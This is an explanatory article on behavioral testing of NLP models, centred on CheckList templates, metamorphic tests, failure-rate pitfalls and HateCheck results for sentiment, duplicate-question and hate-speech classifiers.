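# Behavioral Testing of NLP Models: Templates and Human-AI Test Generation

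## What held-out accuracy hides and what a behavioral test checks

Behavioral testing evaluates a natural language processing (NLP) model by its output on inputs that exercise one particular ability, such as handling negation. The tester writes an input, states what a correct output must look like, and compares the model's output with that description. Software engineers have long tested programs this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the practice to NLP with CheckList, a method in which people write templates that expand into many test inputs. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes the tests and a person guides it. Dissatisfaction with the field's usual measure, accuracy on held-out data, motivated both methods.

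### Accuracy on held-out data

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. In sentiment analysis the labels are usually negative, neutral and positive, and the text might be a film review or a tweet to an airline. The classifier computes a probability for each label, all of which add up to 1. For a complaint about a late flight it might give 0.93 to negative, 0.05 to neutral and 0.02 to positive. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

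To evaluate a classifier, developers collect texts, have people label them, train the model on one part, and set another part aside for testing. Held-out accuracy is the share of the set-aside texts on which the model's prediction matches the human label. It is easy to compute and lets developers compare models. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that it is a useful indicator but argue that it often overestimates how well a model will perform in real use.

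Held-out accuracy can hide a model's errors partly because the held-out texts come from the same collection as the training texts and share its biases. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with photographs in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Suppose the training pictures show only black dogs, and only white or brown cats. Color alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a model can learn to go by color and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog a cat, with high confidence. Held-out pictures from the same collection would contain no white dogs either, so the color rule would score 100% on them. The same thing can happen with text. In one experiment, the researchers deleted whole subgroups of negative sentences from a set of film reviews before training. In another, they trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews.

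An average also hides where the errors lie. *Beyond Accuracy* (2021), the short version of the CheckList paper, describes two research classifiers, based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, that were trained on film reviews. About 18% of the sentences in the reviews' validation set contain a negation, and the classifiers got 91.5% and 93.9% of those right. Yet on simple sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. Breaking the average down by negation would not have revealed this weakness, presumably because many review sentences that contain a "not" also contain other words that indicate the sentiment. The test sentences were about airlines rather than films, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not much of it for RoBERTa, which failed on only 2.6% of airline sentences as plain as "The food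 is not poor".

Rare behaviors all but vanish from the average, and the arithmetic is short. Let a behavior occur in a share $p$ of inputs. If the model gets a share $b$ of those inputs right, and a share $a$ of all the others, its accuracy is

$$A = (1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

If a behavior occurs in 0.5% of inputs ($p = 0.005$) and the model always gets it wrong ($b = 0$), its accuracy is half a percentage point lower than if it always got the behavior right. A classifier that is perfect on everything else would still score 99.5%. A held-out set of 1,000 texts would contain about five examples of the behavior, and the standard error for a classifier with 95% accuracy would be about 0.7 points, which is larger than the half-point loss. On a set of 500 test cases that all show the behavior, the failure rate would be 100%.

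In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did a similar calculation for a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the filter classifies 95% of each kind of page correctly. It then misses 5% of that 0.1%, or one page in 20,000. A reviewer who samples pages at random would have to read about 20,000 of them to find one miss, and about 1,000 of those would be harmless pages that the filter wrongly flagged. Over a billion pages, the filter would miss 50,000 pages with hate speech.

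If future inputs resemble the held-out data and all errors are equally harmful, accuracy is the right measure, and a rare behavior that changes it by half a point deserves little attention. Such a behavior matters more when the inputs shift, when some errors do far more damage than others (such as placing an ad beside a racist page), or when a developer needs to know what to repair in the model.

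### Errors made with high confidence

A confident failure is a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability. Researchers choose the threshold; Lakkaraju and colleagues searched among predictions with confidence above 0.65. AdaTest found many confident failures in commercial sentiment analysis, where neutral statements such as "I am a racial minority" were classified as negative.

A common safeguard misses these errors. Many systems send a text to a human reviewer if its highest label probability is below some threshold, say 0.8, and otherwise act on the prediction. If a classifier gives "The food is not poor" a 0.97 probability of being negative, no reviewer sees the sentence. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes the same arrangement for pictures of cats, where a person checks only the uncertain ones. Raising the threshold to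 0.98 would send "The food is not poor" to a reviewer, along with a great many texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Such errors are usually called "unknown unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld. The model makes them with high confidence, so its output gives no warning, unlike "known unknowns", where it errs with low confidence. Active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples people should label next, mostly picks the cases where the model is least certain. This is sensible for improving a model near its decision boundary, but Attenberg and colleagues write that for finding unknown unknowns, these strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". Ordinary use doesn't always reveal the errors either. A cardholder will report a fraudulent charge that the bank's model let through, but no one may ever notice a hateful page that a filter passed as harmless.

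A test aimed at one behavior makes sense only if errors cluster around behaviors. If confident errors were scattered at random, labeling enormous samples would be almost the only way to find them. There is some evidence that they cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues grouped confidently classified items by similar features and similar confidence, then measured how the errors were distributed across the groups. The entropy of that distribution, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors, was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. In three of the four data sets, the researchers had removed particular subgroups from the training data, which built in some of the clustering, but white dogs and double negatives are the kind of gap that real data sets have.

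Newer and larger models still make confident errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that language models can produce false statements with high certainty even when separate checks show that they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) also reports such errors in larger models and in instruction-tuned models. Separate measurements are needed to establish how confident models are when they fail behavioral tests.

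### Black-box testing and the oracle problem

Behavioral testing, which software engineers also call black-box testing, checks a system through its inputs and outputs, without knowledge of its internal structure. A tester can therefore run the same tests on language models with different designs and training data, including commercial models that are available only over the internet.

A tester needs some way of telling a right output from a wrong one. Software engineers call this a test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to a 1978 work by William Howden. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is trivial. Often no oracle is available, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. The extreme case is a program that people wrote because they did not know the answer. When no automatic oracle is good enough,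 a person has to judge each output, which is slow and expensive.

Unlabelled tweets are plentiful, but a person has to label each one before anyone can tell whether a sentiment classifier got it wrong. One way around this is to write inputs so simple that the right label is obvious in advance, such as "This was a good flight."

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Metamorphic testing is another way to test programs whose outputs are hard to verify. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), where one example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a distance of 34 is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions. So the tester swaps the two points and runs the program again. If the distances differ, the program has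 a fault, and the tester doesn't need the true distance to find it. The tester can also pick any stop on the reported route and check that the shortest distances from the start to that stop and from there to the end add up to the original distance.

The general form is an implication between two relations. For a program $f$ and inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big),$$

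where $R_i$ relates the inputs (the same two points in reverse order) and $R_o$ relates the outputs (equal distances). The test fails when the inputs stand in the first relation and the outputs do not stand in the second. In sentiment analysis, $R_i$ might be "the same tweet with another city's name in it" and $R_o$ "the same label". CheckList takes two of its three kinds of test from this idea.

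Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from 44 earlier papers, 32 of them for sentiment analysis. They applied 36 of these relations to three language models from 2023 and 2024, running about 560,000 tests across four tasks. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the tool that came out of this work, still calls the approach underexplored for language models.

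Metamorphic testing does not need labels, but the researchers' data sets had them, so they could see what the method misses. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation still held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation broke. The relations therefore flagged only a little over a quarter of the wrong original answers. This is expected, because a consistently wrong model passes any test of consistency. A classifier that labels "The food is not poor" negative with great confidence will very likely do the same with "The soup is not poor", and pass. Held-out accuracy is worst at showing confident, systematic errors, and a tester who checks only whether the label stays the same may miss them too. Catching them usually requires an expectation about the answer itself.

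In about 11% of tests, the relation broke even though the original answer was right. Checking only the original answers would have missed these cases, though they may not all be faults. When the researchers examined 967 broken relations by hand, 62% were real faults. The most common source of false alarms was the step that altered the text. For example, replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review is supposed to preserve the meaning, but it may well make the review more positive, in which case a higher score is not an error.

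### The jobs in a testing process

A test case is one input, or a pair of related inputs, together with an expectation, the condition that the output must meet. Any testing process, by hand or by machine, involves the same jobs:

1. Choose what to test. Somebody decides that negation matters for this classifier, and that sentences which turn around at the end are worth a look.
2. Write the inputs, for instance "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."
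3. State the expectation. Here the label should be positive or neutral. For a pair of inputs it might be that the label stays the same.
4. Run the target model (the model under test) and compare its output with the expectation.
5. Check the apparent failures. A test case is valid if its input makes sense and its expectation is correct, and only a valid test case that the model does not pass counts as a failure. One of AdaTest's suggestions was that "I am tired of being silenced" should not come out as negative; a model that "fails" this has done nothing wrong.
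6. Organize the failures, so that forty odd sentences become one statement about what the model gets wrong, which a developer can act on and test again after a repair.

Running the model is the only fully automatic step. CheckList leaves most of the other steps to people and gives them tools for writing inputs in bulk. AdaTest has a language model do most of the writing. The reasoning is that the model can generate hundreds of suggestions, many of them invalid, while people write tests slowly but can quickly tell whether one is valid.

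## How CheckList turns capabilities into test cases

A tester who uses CheckList fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, the general abilities that the task requires, and the columns are three types of test. The tester tries to think of at least one test for each cell, which leads them to tests they might otherwise have overlooked.

### The matrix of capabilities and test types

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to test. The examples below come from their tests for sentiment analysis and duplicate question detection, in which a model predicts whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

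| Capability | What it covers | Example | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | Positive |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms, categories | "How can I become more vocal?" / "How can I become more outspoken?" | Duplicates |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant changes | "no thanks" → "no thakns" | Same label |
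| Named entities | Names of people and places | "San Jose" → "Denver" in a tweet | Same label |
| Fairness | Treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman." | Neutral |
| Temporal | Order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | Positive |
| Negation | Words such as "not" | "It isn't a lousy customer service." | Positive or neutral |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "If Joshua and Chloe were alone, do you think he would reject her?" / the same with "she would reject him" | Not duplicates |
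| Semantic role labeling | Who does what to whom | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Duplicates |
| Logic | Symmetry and consistency | The same two questions in reverse order | Same answer |

Software engineers usually test a program's components one at a time. A sentiment classifier has no separate component for negation, so CheckList tests capabilities instead. Its list of capabilities is a starting point that users can extend. For example, the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment model added text length as a capability when it tried CheckList.

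The same capabilities apply to different tasks, but the expected behavior depends on the task. If a tester replaces a person's name in a tweet, the tweet's sentiment should stay the same. In duplicate question detection, replacing the name in both questions should also not affect whether they are duplicates, but replacing it in only one should make the pair non-duplicates.

A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple inputs with known labels that tests one behavior, much as a programmer's unit test checks a small piece of code. For example, a sentiment model should label "I despised that aircraft" as negative. MFTs are good at catching models that use shortcuts to handle complicated texts, because a short sentence contains few other clues.

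In an invariance test (INV), the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's prediction. One INV test swaps place names, for example replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet where someone asks JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba.

In a directional expectation test (DIR), the change to the input should move the output in a known direction. If the tester adds "I abhor you." to a tweet to an airline, the sentiment should not become more positive. The expectation can also be a particular label. For example, "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but replacing "England" with "Turkey" in the second question should change the label to non-duplicate.

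Some cells are empty in the matrix that Ribeiro and colleagues use to introduce CheckList. Negation has an MFT but no INV or DIR test, and named entities have no DIR test. An MFT checks whether an output is correct, while INV tests and most DIR tests check the relation between two outputs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applies software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, describes CheckList as checking only the relation between outputs.

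### Expanding one template

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a classifier understands a positive verb with a negation in front of it. They write one sentence, "I didn't love the food." Then they replace the words that could vary with slots, which gives a template that Ribeiro and colleagues use as an example:

`I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.`

Next, the tester lists words or phrases for each slot. Short lists are enough to show the arithmetic:

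- NEGATION: didn't, don't, can't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like, enjoy, appreciate
- THING: food, flight, service, seat, crew

CheckList combines every entry with every entry in the other lists (the Cartesian product), so the number of cases is the product of the lengths of the lists:

$$N = 3 \times 4 \times 5 = 60.$$

The tester labels the template "negative" once, and that label applies to all 60 sentences. Twelve fillers and one label produce 60 labelled cases, and a sixth noun would add another 12.

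The tester then runs the classifier. Say it gives "I didn't love the food." a 0.91 probability of being negative. That case passes. For "I can't say I love the food." it gives 0.11 to negative, 0.17 to neutral and 0.72 to positive, so that case fails. Invented results for the whole test might look like this:

| Negation phrase | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| didn't | 20 | 1 | 5% |
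| don't | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| can't say I | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 60 | 18 | 30% |

The failure rate of the test is 18/60, or 30%. The breakdown is more useful to a developer than the total because it shows that the classifier mostly handles "didn't" and "don't" but not "can't say I". Someone who had written only "I didn't love the food" would have seen the test pass and missed the bug. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people without templates often missed bugs in this way, even when they were testing the right concept.

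Real tests are larger. In their conference talk, Ribeiro and colleagues report 500 cases for each sentiment test and 1,000 for each test of duplicate questions. A tester can save a group of tests as a test suite and run it on another model. According to *CheckList*, the documentation of their open-source tool (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the developer of a new sentiment model only has to supply a file with four numbers for each text: the predicted label and the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive.

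### Fillers from a masked language model

Thinking of fillers is tedious, and people run out of ideas, so CheckList gets suggestions from RoBERTa, a masked language model. Such a model is trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text from the words on either side. Given a sentence with a gap, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and CheckList displays the most likely ones.

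For "I really [blank] the flight.", RoBERTa's suggestions include *enjoyed*, *liked*, *loved* and *regret*. All four more or less fit, but they don't express the same sentiment. RoBERTa ranks words by how well they fit the sentence and has no information about which label the tester wants, so the tester sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists to reuse in other templates. In an example from the talk, the suggestions for "This is a [blank] book" are *good*, *great*, *beautiful*, *big*, *nice* and *bad*. The tester is collecting positive adjectives and rejects *big* and *bad*.

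The words that fill a blank don't need sorting if they don't affect the label. For example, "This is a good [blank]" produces nouns such as *idea*, *sign* and *thing*, all of which keep the sentence positive. A template can also have two blanks in a row, which gives phrases like "a good history lesson" and "a good chess move".

The tool can also combine RoBERTa with WordNet, a database that records which words are synonyms or antonyms. RoBERTa's ranking doesn't separate the two. Its first five replacements for *good* in "This is a good movie" are *great*, *horror*, *bad*, *terrible* and *cult*. WordNet can identify words with the right relation in meaning, and RoBERTa can filter out those that don't suit the sentence. For example, WordNet's antonyms for *bad* include *unregretful*, which doesn't suit a sentence about a book.

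CheckList has ready-made lists of names, countries, cities, nationalities, religions and sexual orientations. The names of people and places come from Wikidata and, according to the documentation, are skewed toward those that appear on Wikipedia. RoBERTa's suggestions are probably also skewed toward common words, since it ranks them by likelihood. To test how a model handles rare words, a tester still has to supply them.

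### Tests on unlabelled text

Templates produce tidy sentences that few customers would write. INV and DIR tests, the two types that come from metamorphic testing, can instead use real, unlabeled text. Ribeiro and colleagues started from a collection of tweets to airlines.

The tester writes or selects a perturbation, a function that takes a text and returns one or more altered versions. In an example from the documentation, the function returns two copies of any sentence containing the name John, one with Luke instead and one with Mark. It turns "John is a man" and "John is an apostle" into test cases, each with the original and two variants, and skips "Mary is a woman" because there is nothing to replace. Ready-made functions insert typos, add or remove contractions, add negations and swap names or locations.

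CheckList runs the model on the original input and on each variant, then compares the outputs. For example, adding a random Twitter handle to the end of "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme." should not change the prediction, whatever the right label is.

CheckList's perturbations have a forerunner in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed a way to find simple replacement rules that preserve the meaning of many inputs but change a model's predictions. In one example from the later talk, the answer from a model that answers questions about pictures changed from "6" to "2" when "How many jets?" became "How many jets??". That method searches for changes that make a particular model fail, whereas a CheckList perturbation is usually chosen without reference to the model, and the failure rate then shows how often it makes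 the model fail.

Perturbation functions are harder to write than single test sentences, but one function can produce hundreds of cases. These cases are limited by what the collection contains. If hardly any tweets have a negation at the end of a sentence, altering tweets will not test that behavior, and the tester has to write sentences from scratch.

### What counts as a failure

An MFT case fails if the predicted label is not among the accepted labels. The result depends only on the label, so the failure rate does not measure how much probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

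An INV case fails only if the predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues write only "the probability", which most naturally means the probability of the label that the model predicted for the original text. Without the 0.1 margin, a text almost exactly between two labels could fail when the probability moves by only 0.01.

The DIR tests for sentiment use the same margin but do not involve the label. Let $s$ be the sentiment score of the original text and $s'$ the score after the tester has added a sentence. With a negative sentence, such as "You are lame.", the case fails if

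$$s' - s > 0.1.$$

When the added sentence is positive, the test case fails if $s - s' > 0.1$. The score does not have to move in the expected direction, as long as it does not move far in the opposite one. A stricter rule would cause problems for a sentence like "@USAirways your service sucks.", which may already have a score so close to zero that an added insult cannot lower it much. However, the lenient rule also means that a model that ignores the added sentence always passes.

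BERT and RoBERTa, the two research models in the sentiment tests, were trained on data labeled only positive or negative, so they never output "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues therefore count their prediction as neutral if the probability of positive is between 1/3 and 2/3.

The table applies these rules to invented outputs from such a model. The INV column is for a change that should not affect the prediction, and the DIR column is for an added negative sentence. Because there are only two labels, the probabilities of positive and negative change by the same amount in opposite directions.

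| Probability of positive, before → after | Label, before → after | INV | DIR (negative sentence added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.70 | positive → positive | pass | pass |
| 0.64 → 0.69 | neutral → positive | pass | pass |
| 0.60 → 0.75 | neutral → positive | fail | fail |
| 0.75 → 0.90 | positive → positive | pass | fail |
| 0.72 → 0.30 | positive → negative | fail | pass |

A drop in the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 passes the INV test, even though the change to the input had a large effect. A tester who wants to catch such drops can write a different expectation, which is a function that returns a number for each case. A number above zero is a pass, and zero or below is a failure, with larger negative numbers for worse failures. If the function returns nothing, the tool leaves that case out of the count.

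### Fillers and perturbations that spoil the expectation

Every case generated from a template gets the template's label, so one unsuitable filler mislabels a whole block of cases. Suppose the tester in the worked example uses RoBERTa to fill the blank in "I didn't [blank] the food" and accepts *mind* as a fifth verb. "I didn't mind the food" is not a complaint, so 15 of the $3 \times 5 \times 5 = 75$ cases now have the wrong label. If the classifier correctly labels all 15 as neutral or positive, CheckList counts 15 more failures, and the failure rate rises from 30% to 33/75, or 44%, even though the classifier has made no new errors. If it wrongly labels them negative, CheckList counts those errors as passes.

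Slots that seem harmless can cause the same problem. One sample test in the documentation fills the blank in "This is a great [blank]" with nouns suggested by RoBERTa, without filtering them, and labels every resulting sentence positive. That label is right for "This is a great idea" but would be wrong for "This is a great loss."

Even published expected labels need checking. The CheckList paper's sentiment tests include "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with the expected label negative, although the answer is positive. This is probably a misprint in the table rather than a fault in the test, because RoBERTa failed only 3.0% of the cases. A competent model would have failed far more if every such sentence had carried the wrong label.

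Some fillers make a template ungrammatical. CheckList chooses between "a" and "an" in English, so one template can produce both "a lawyer" and "an accountant". But *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) points out that CheckList cannot maintain agreement between several parts of a sentence, as many languages require. In Portuguese, replacing "João" with "Maria" in "O João é um brasileiro" means changing three other words as well, to give "A Maria é uma brasileira". *Multilingual CheckList* (K, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), which generated templates in Hindi and nine other languages, notes that a model may fail a test simply because the sentence is badly formed. Such a failure reveals little about the capability being tested.

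Perturbations carry a similar risk. Swapping two neighboring letters usually gives an obvious typo, but it can turn "I was scared" into "I was sacred", which removes the word that made the sentence negative. An INV test requires the perturbation to preserve the correct label, but not necessarily the meaning. In one CheckList example, RoBERTa replaces a neutral word in a tweet, changing "should I be concerned that I'm about to fly" to "should I be concerned when I'm about to fly". The meaning changes, but the sentiment stays about the same, so the test's expectation still holds.

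Other perturbations are likely, but not certain, to have the intended effect. For one DIR test on duplicate questions, Ribeiro and colleagues keep a question's first word and its names, let RoBERTa fill in the rest, and expect the result not to be a duplicate. For example, "What are the requirements for selection into MIT?" becomes "What was MIT?", which is a different question. But RoBERTa could occasionally write a paraphrase, and a model that correctly labeled it a duplicate would fail the test.

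### Many cases from few templates

Sixty cases from one template contain much less information than 60 sentences by different people. In the worked example, the outcome depends mainly on the negation phrase, and there are only three of those. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If each cluster has $m$ cases and the outcomes within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth about

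$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the invented results above, $m = 20$ and $\rho$ comes to about 0.46, so the 60 cases are worth about six as evidence on how the classifier handles negation phrases in general. More nouns would barely help. More phrases would, and so would more templates. K and colleagues take this into account when they compare test suites: they count the distinct templates and fillers, and they measure how closely the cases from each template resemble those from the others.

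Rewording a template can change the result of a test for social bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier work without changing their essential content. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". A small group of NLP experts reviewed the new versions. The researchers then checked whether a sentiment classifier scored sentences about men and women significantly differently. The conclusion changed for 13 of 40 reworded templates: a significant bias in favor of men disappeared in nine, appeared in three, and reversed in one. Some of these differences may be small shifts across the threshold of significance, but a verdict based only on the original template would still have been weakly supported.

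Generating many cases from a template does not prevent its wording from affecting the results. For another task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Seshadri and colleagues tested a single template that earlier researchers had expanded into roughly two million cases. The right answer was always "neutral". They compared how often the model gave that answer for sentences with female words and for sentences with male words. The difference (female minus male) was −0.114 with the original template and 0.175 after they put it into the passive voice.

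Totals over several templates are also harder to interpret, because each template's weight depends on the lengths of its word lists. In a toxicity detection test in the same study, one template produced about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences, so the overall figure was almost the same as the figure for that template.

### What a failure rate depends on

The choice of words within a template also changes the failure rate, even when the classifier stays the same. If the tester in the worked example leaves out "can't say I", the rate falls from 30% to 10%. If they keep it and add "can't claim I" and "wouldn't say I", and the classifier fails on those as often as on "can't say I", the rate rises to 46%.

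A template from the CheckList paper shows the same effect with real outputs. A question-answering model reads a text of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is." and then answers "Who is a doctor?" With men's names in the first position and women's in the second, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two lists, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time. For *secretary*, the pattern was reversed, and the model wrongly picked the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. The separate lists reveal that the model's errors follow a stereotype about occupations. A tester who drew both names from one mixed list, with the two orders equally common, would have found a failure rate of about 46% for *doctor* and might have concluded that the model was poor at negation.

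A failure rate therefore applies to the mix of inputs the tester chose and does not estimate how often the model will fail in use. In their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues say that the exact rate is less interesting than whether it is "high enough", and that where to draw that line can be subjective. A tester might reasonably accept many failures on a test if they all involve rare words.

The CheckList paper also warns that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. BERT and RoBERTa failed almost every case of a negation test with sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be labeled neutral. They also failed most neutral sentences without negation, such as "The company is Australian." Their training data had no neutral label, so their failures on the negation test are weak evidence about whether they understand "not".

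## What template test suites have found and missed

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment tests in November 2019 on three commercial services: Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend. They got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, whose accuracy on held-out film reviews was 92.7% and 94.8%.

### Failure rates in 2019 and 2020

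The table gives failure rates in percent for some of the sentiment tests.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with clear sentiment: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Simple negation: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
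| Neutral words after the negation: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Change over time: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Question answered with "no": "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Place name swapped in a tweet | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
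| Random link or Twitter handle added to a tweet | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

All three services failed nearly every case with a negation at the end of the sentence. A classifier that picked one of three labels at random would fail only a third of those cases, since both "positive" and "neutral" count as correct. A failure rate near 100% therefore suggests that the services follow a rule, probably that a word like "awful" makes a sentence negative whatever comes after it.

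Held-out accuracy gave little sign of this. BERT and RoBERTa differed by only 2.4 points on film reviews containing a negation (91.5% and 93.9%), but by 78 points on sentences with a negation at the end.

The two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, did better than the commercial services on almost every test that didn't depend on the neutral label. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising because the companies list social media as a use for their services and improve them with customer feedback, while the research models had learned sentiment from film reviews.

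The services did pass the simplest fairness test. They labeled every sentence like "I am a black woman" neutral, whereas BERT always gave a negative label when the slot contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and a positive one for "Asian" or "straight". The researchers warned that passing such a test did not mean the services were fair, and AdaTest later found confident errors on similar statements, such as "I am a racial minority".

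In duplicate question detection, BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3% accuracy on held-out data, above the human score on that benchmark. Yet RoBERTa labeled 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as non-duplicates, though they mean the same thing. It also labeled every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as duplicates, though their meanings differ.

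BERT and RoBERTa each did better on one of two tests of the temporal capability. BERT failed every case of a test that contrasted someone's life before and after becoming an agent, and RoBERTa failed none. On the other test, RoBERTa treated pairs such as "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?" as duplicates in 96.8% of cases, against 61.8% for BERT.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger BERT model for reading comprehension that scored 93.2 out of 100 on its benchmark. It failed every test case with a negation in the question. Given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor.", it answered "Who is not an actor?" with "Mark". It also failed every case that required working out whom "he" or "she" referred to.

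Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the tables don't show how often a typical test exposes a problem. Even in this selection, no invariance test had a failure rate above 24.8%, while many minimum functionality tests had rates near 100%. This is surely partly because a model can pass an invariance test by being consistently wrong. The researchers would have missed most of their worst findings if they had tested only for consistency.

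### Two studies of people using CheckList

Microsoft's sentiment team already had its own test sets for negation and emojis and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team to a session of about five hours and explained CheckList without revealing their own tests. The team came up with roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered cases that were new to the researchers, such as hashtags ("#IHateYou") and implicit negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many previously unknown bugs and planned to fix them.

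That is encouraging, but the researchers helped write the code and there was no comparison group. A team that spends five hours looking for bugs in its own product will probably find some with any method.

The other study compared three groups. Eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from academia, spent two hours testing how well BERT detects duplicate questions. Six got no further help, six got short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and the template tools. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated each bug from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with it should be in production). The table shows averages per person.

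| | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities alone, which is just a page of suggestions, accounted for 3.3 of the 4.0 additional bugs. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 0.8 if the spreads in the paper (±1.7 and ±0.9) are standard deviations.

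Two hours may be too short to show how useful templates are, because people also had to learn the tool in that time. Templates would be more useful to a developer who reruns the same tests on every new version of a model.

### HateCheck and the need for contrasts

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite for one task, hate speech detection, in which a classifier labels a text as hateful or not. They counted a text as hateful if it abuses a protected group or people for belonging to one. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations that deal with online hate. This gave 59 candidate behaviors, of which they kept 29, leaving out those on which people disagree, such as hateful jokes.

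Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful text. The other eleven contain harmless cases, each differing as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Other harmless cases negate a hateful statement ("No Muslim deserves to die") or quote one to condemn it, which is a form of counter-speech.

Templates produced 3,495 of the 3,901 original cases. Five trained annotators labeled each case, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and every case generated from the same templates, which left 3,728.

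They tested two BERT classifiers, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | BERT (first collection) | BERT (second collection) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
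| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective caught every direct threat but flagged nearly every sentence that negated hate. A platform that used it to remove posts could take down those of people who object to hate speech. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it labeled almost everything harmless, as the top row shows. A tester who had written only the harmless cases would have judged it the best of the four.

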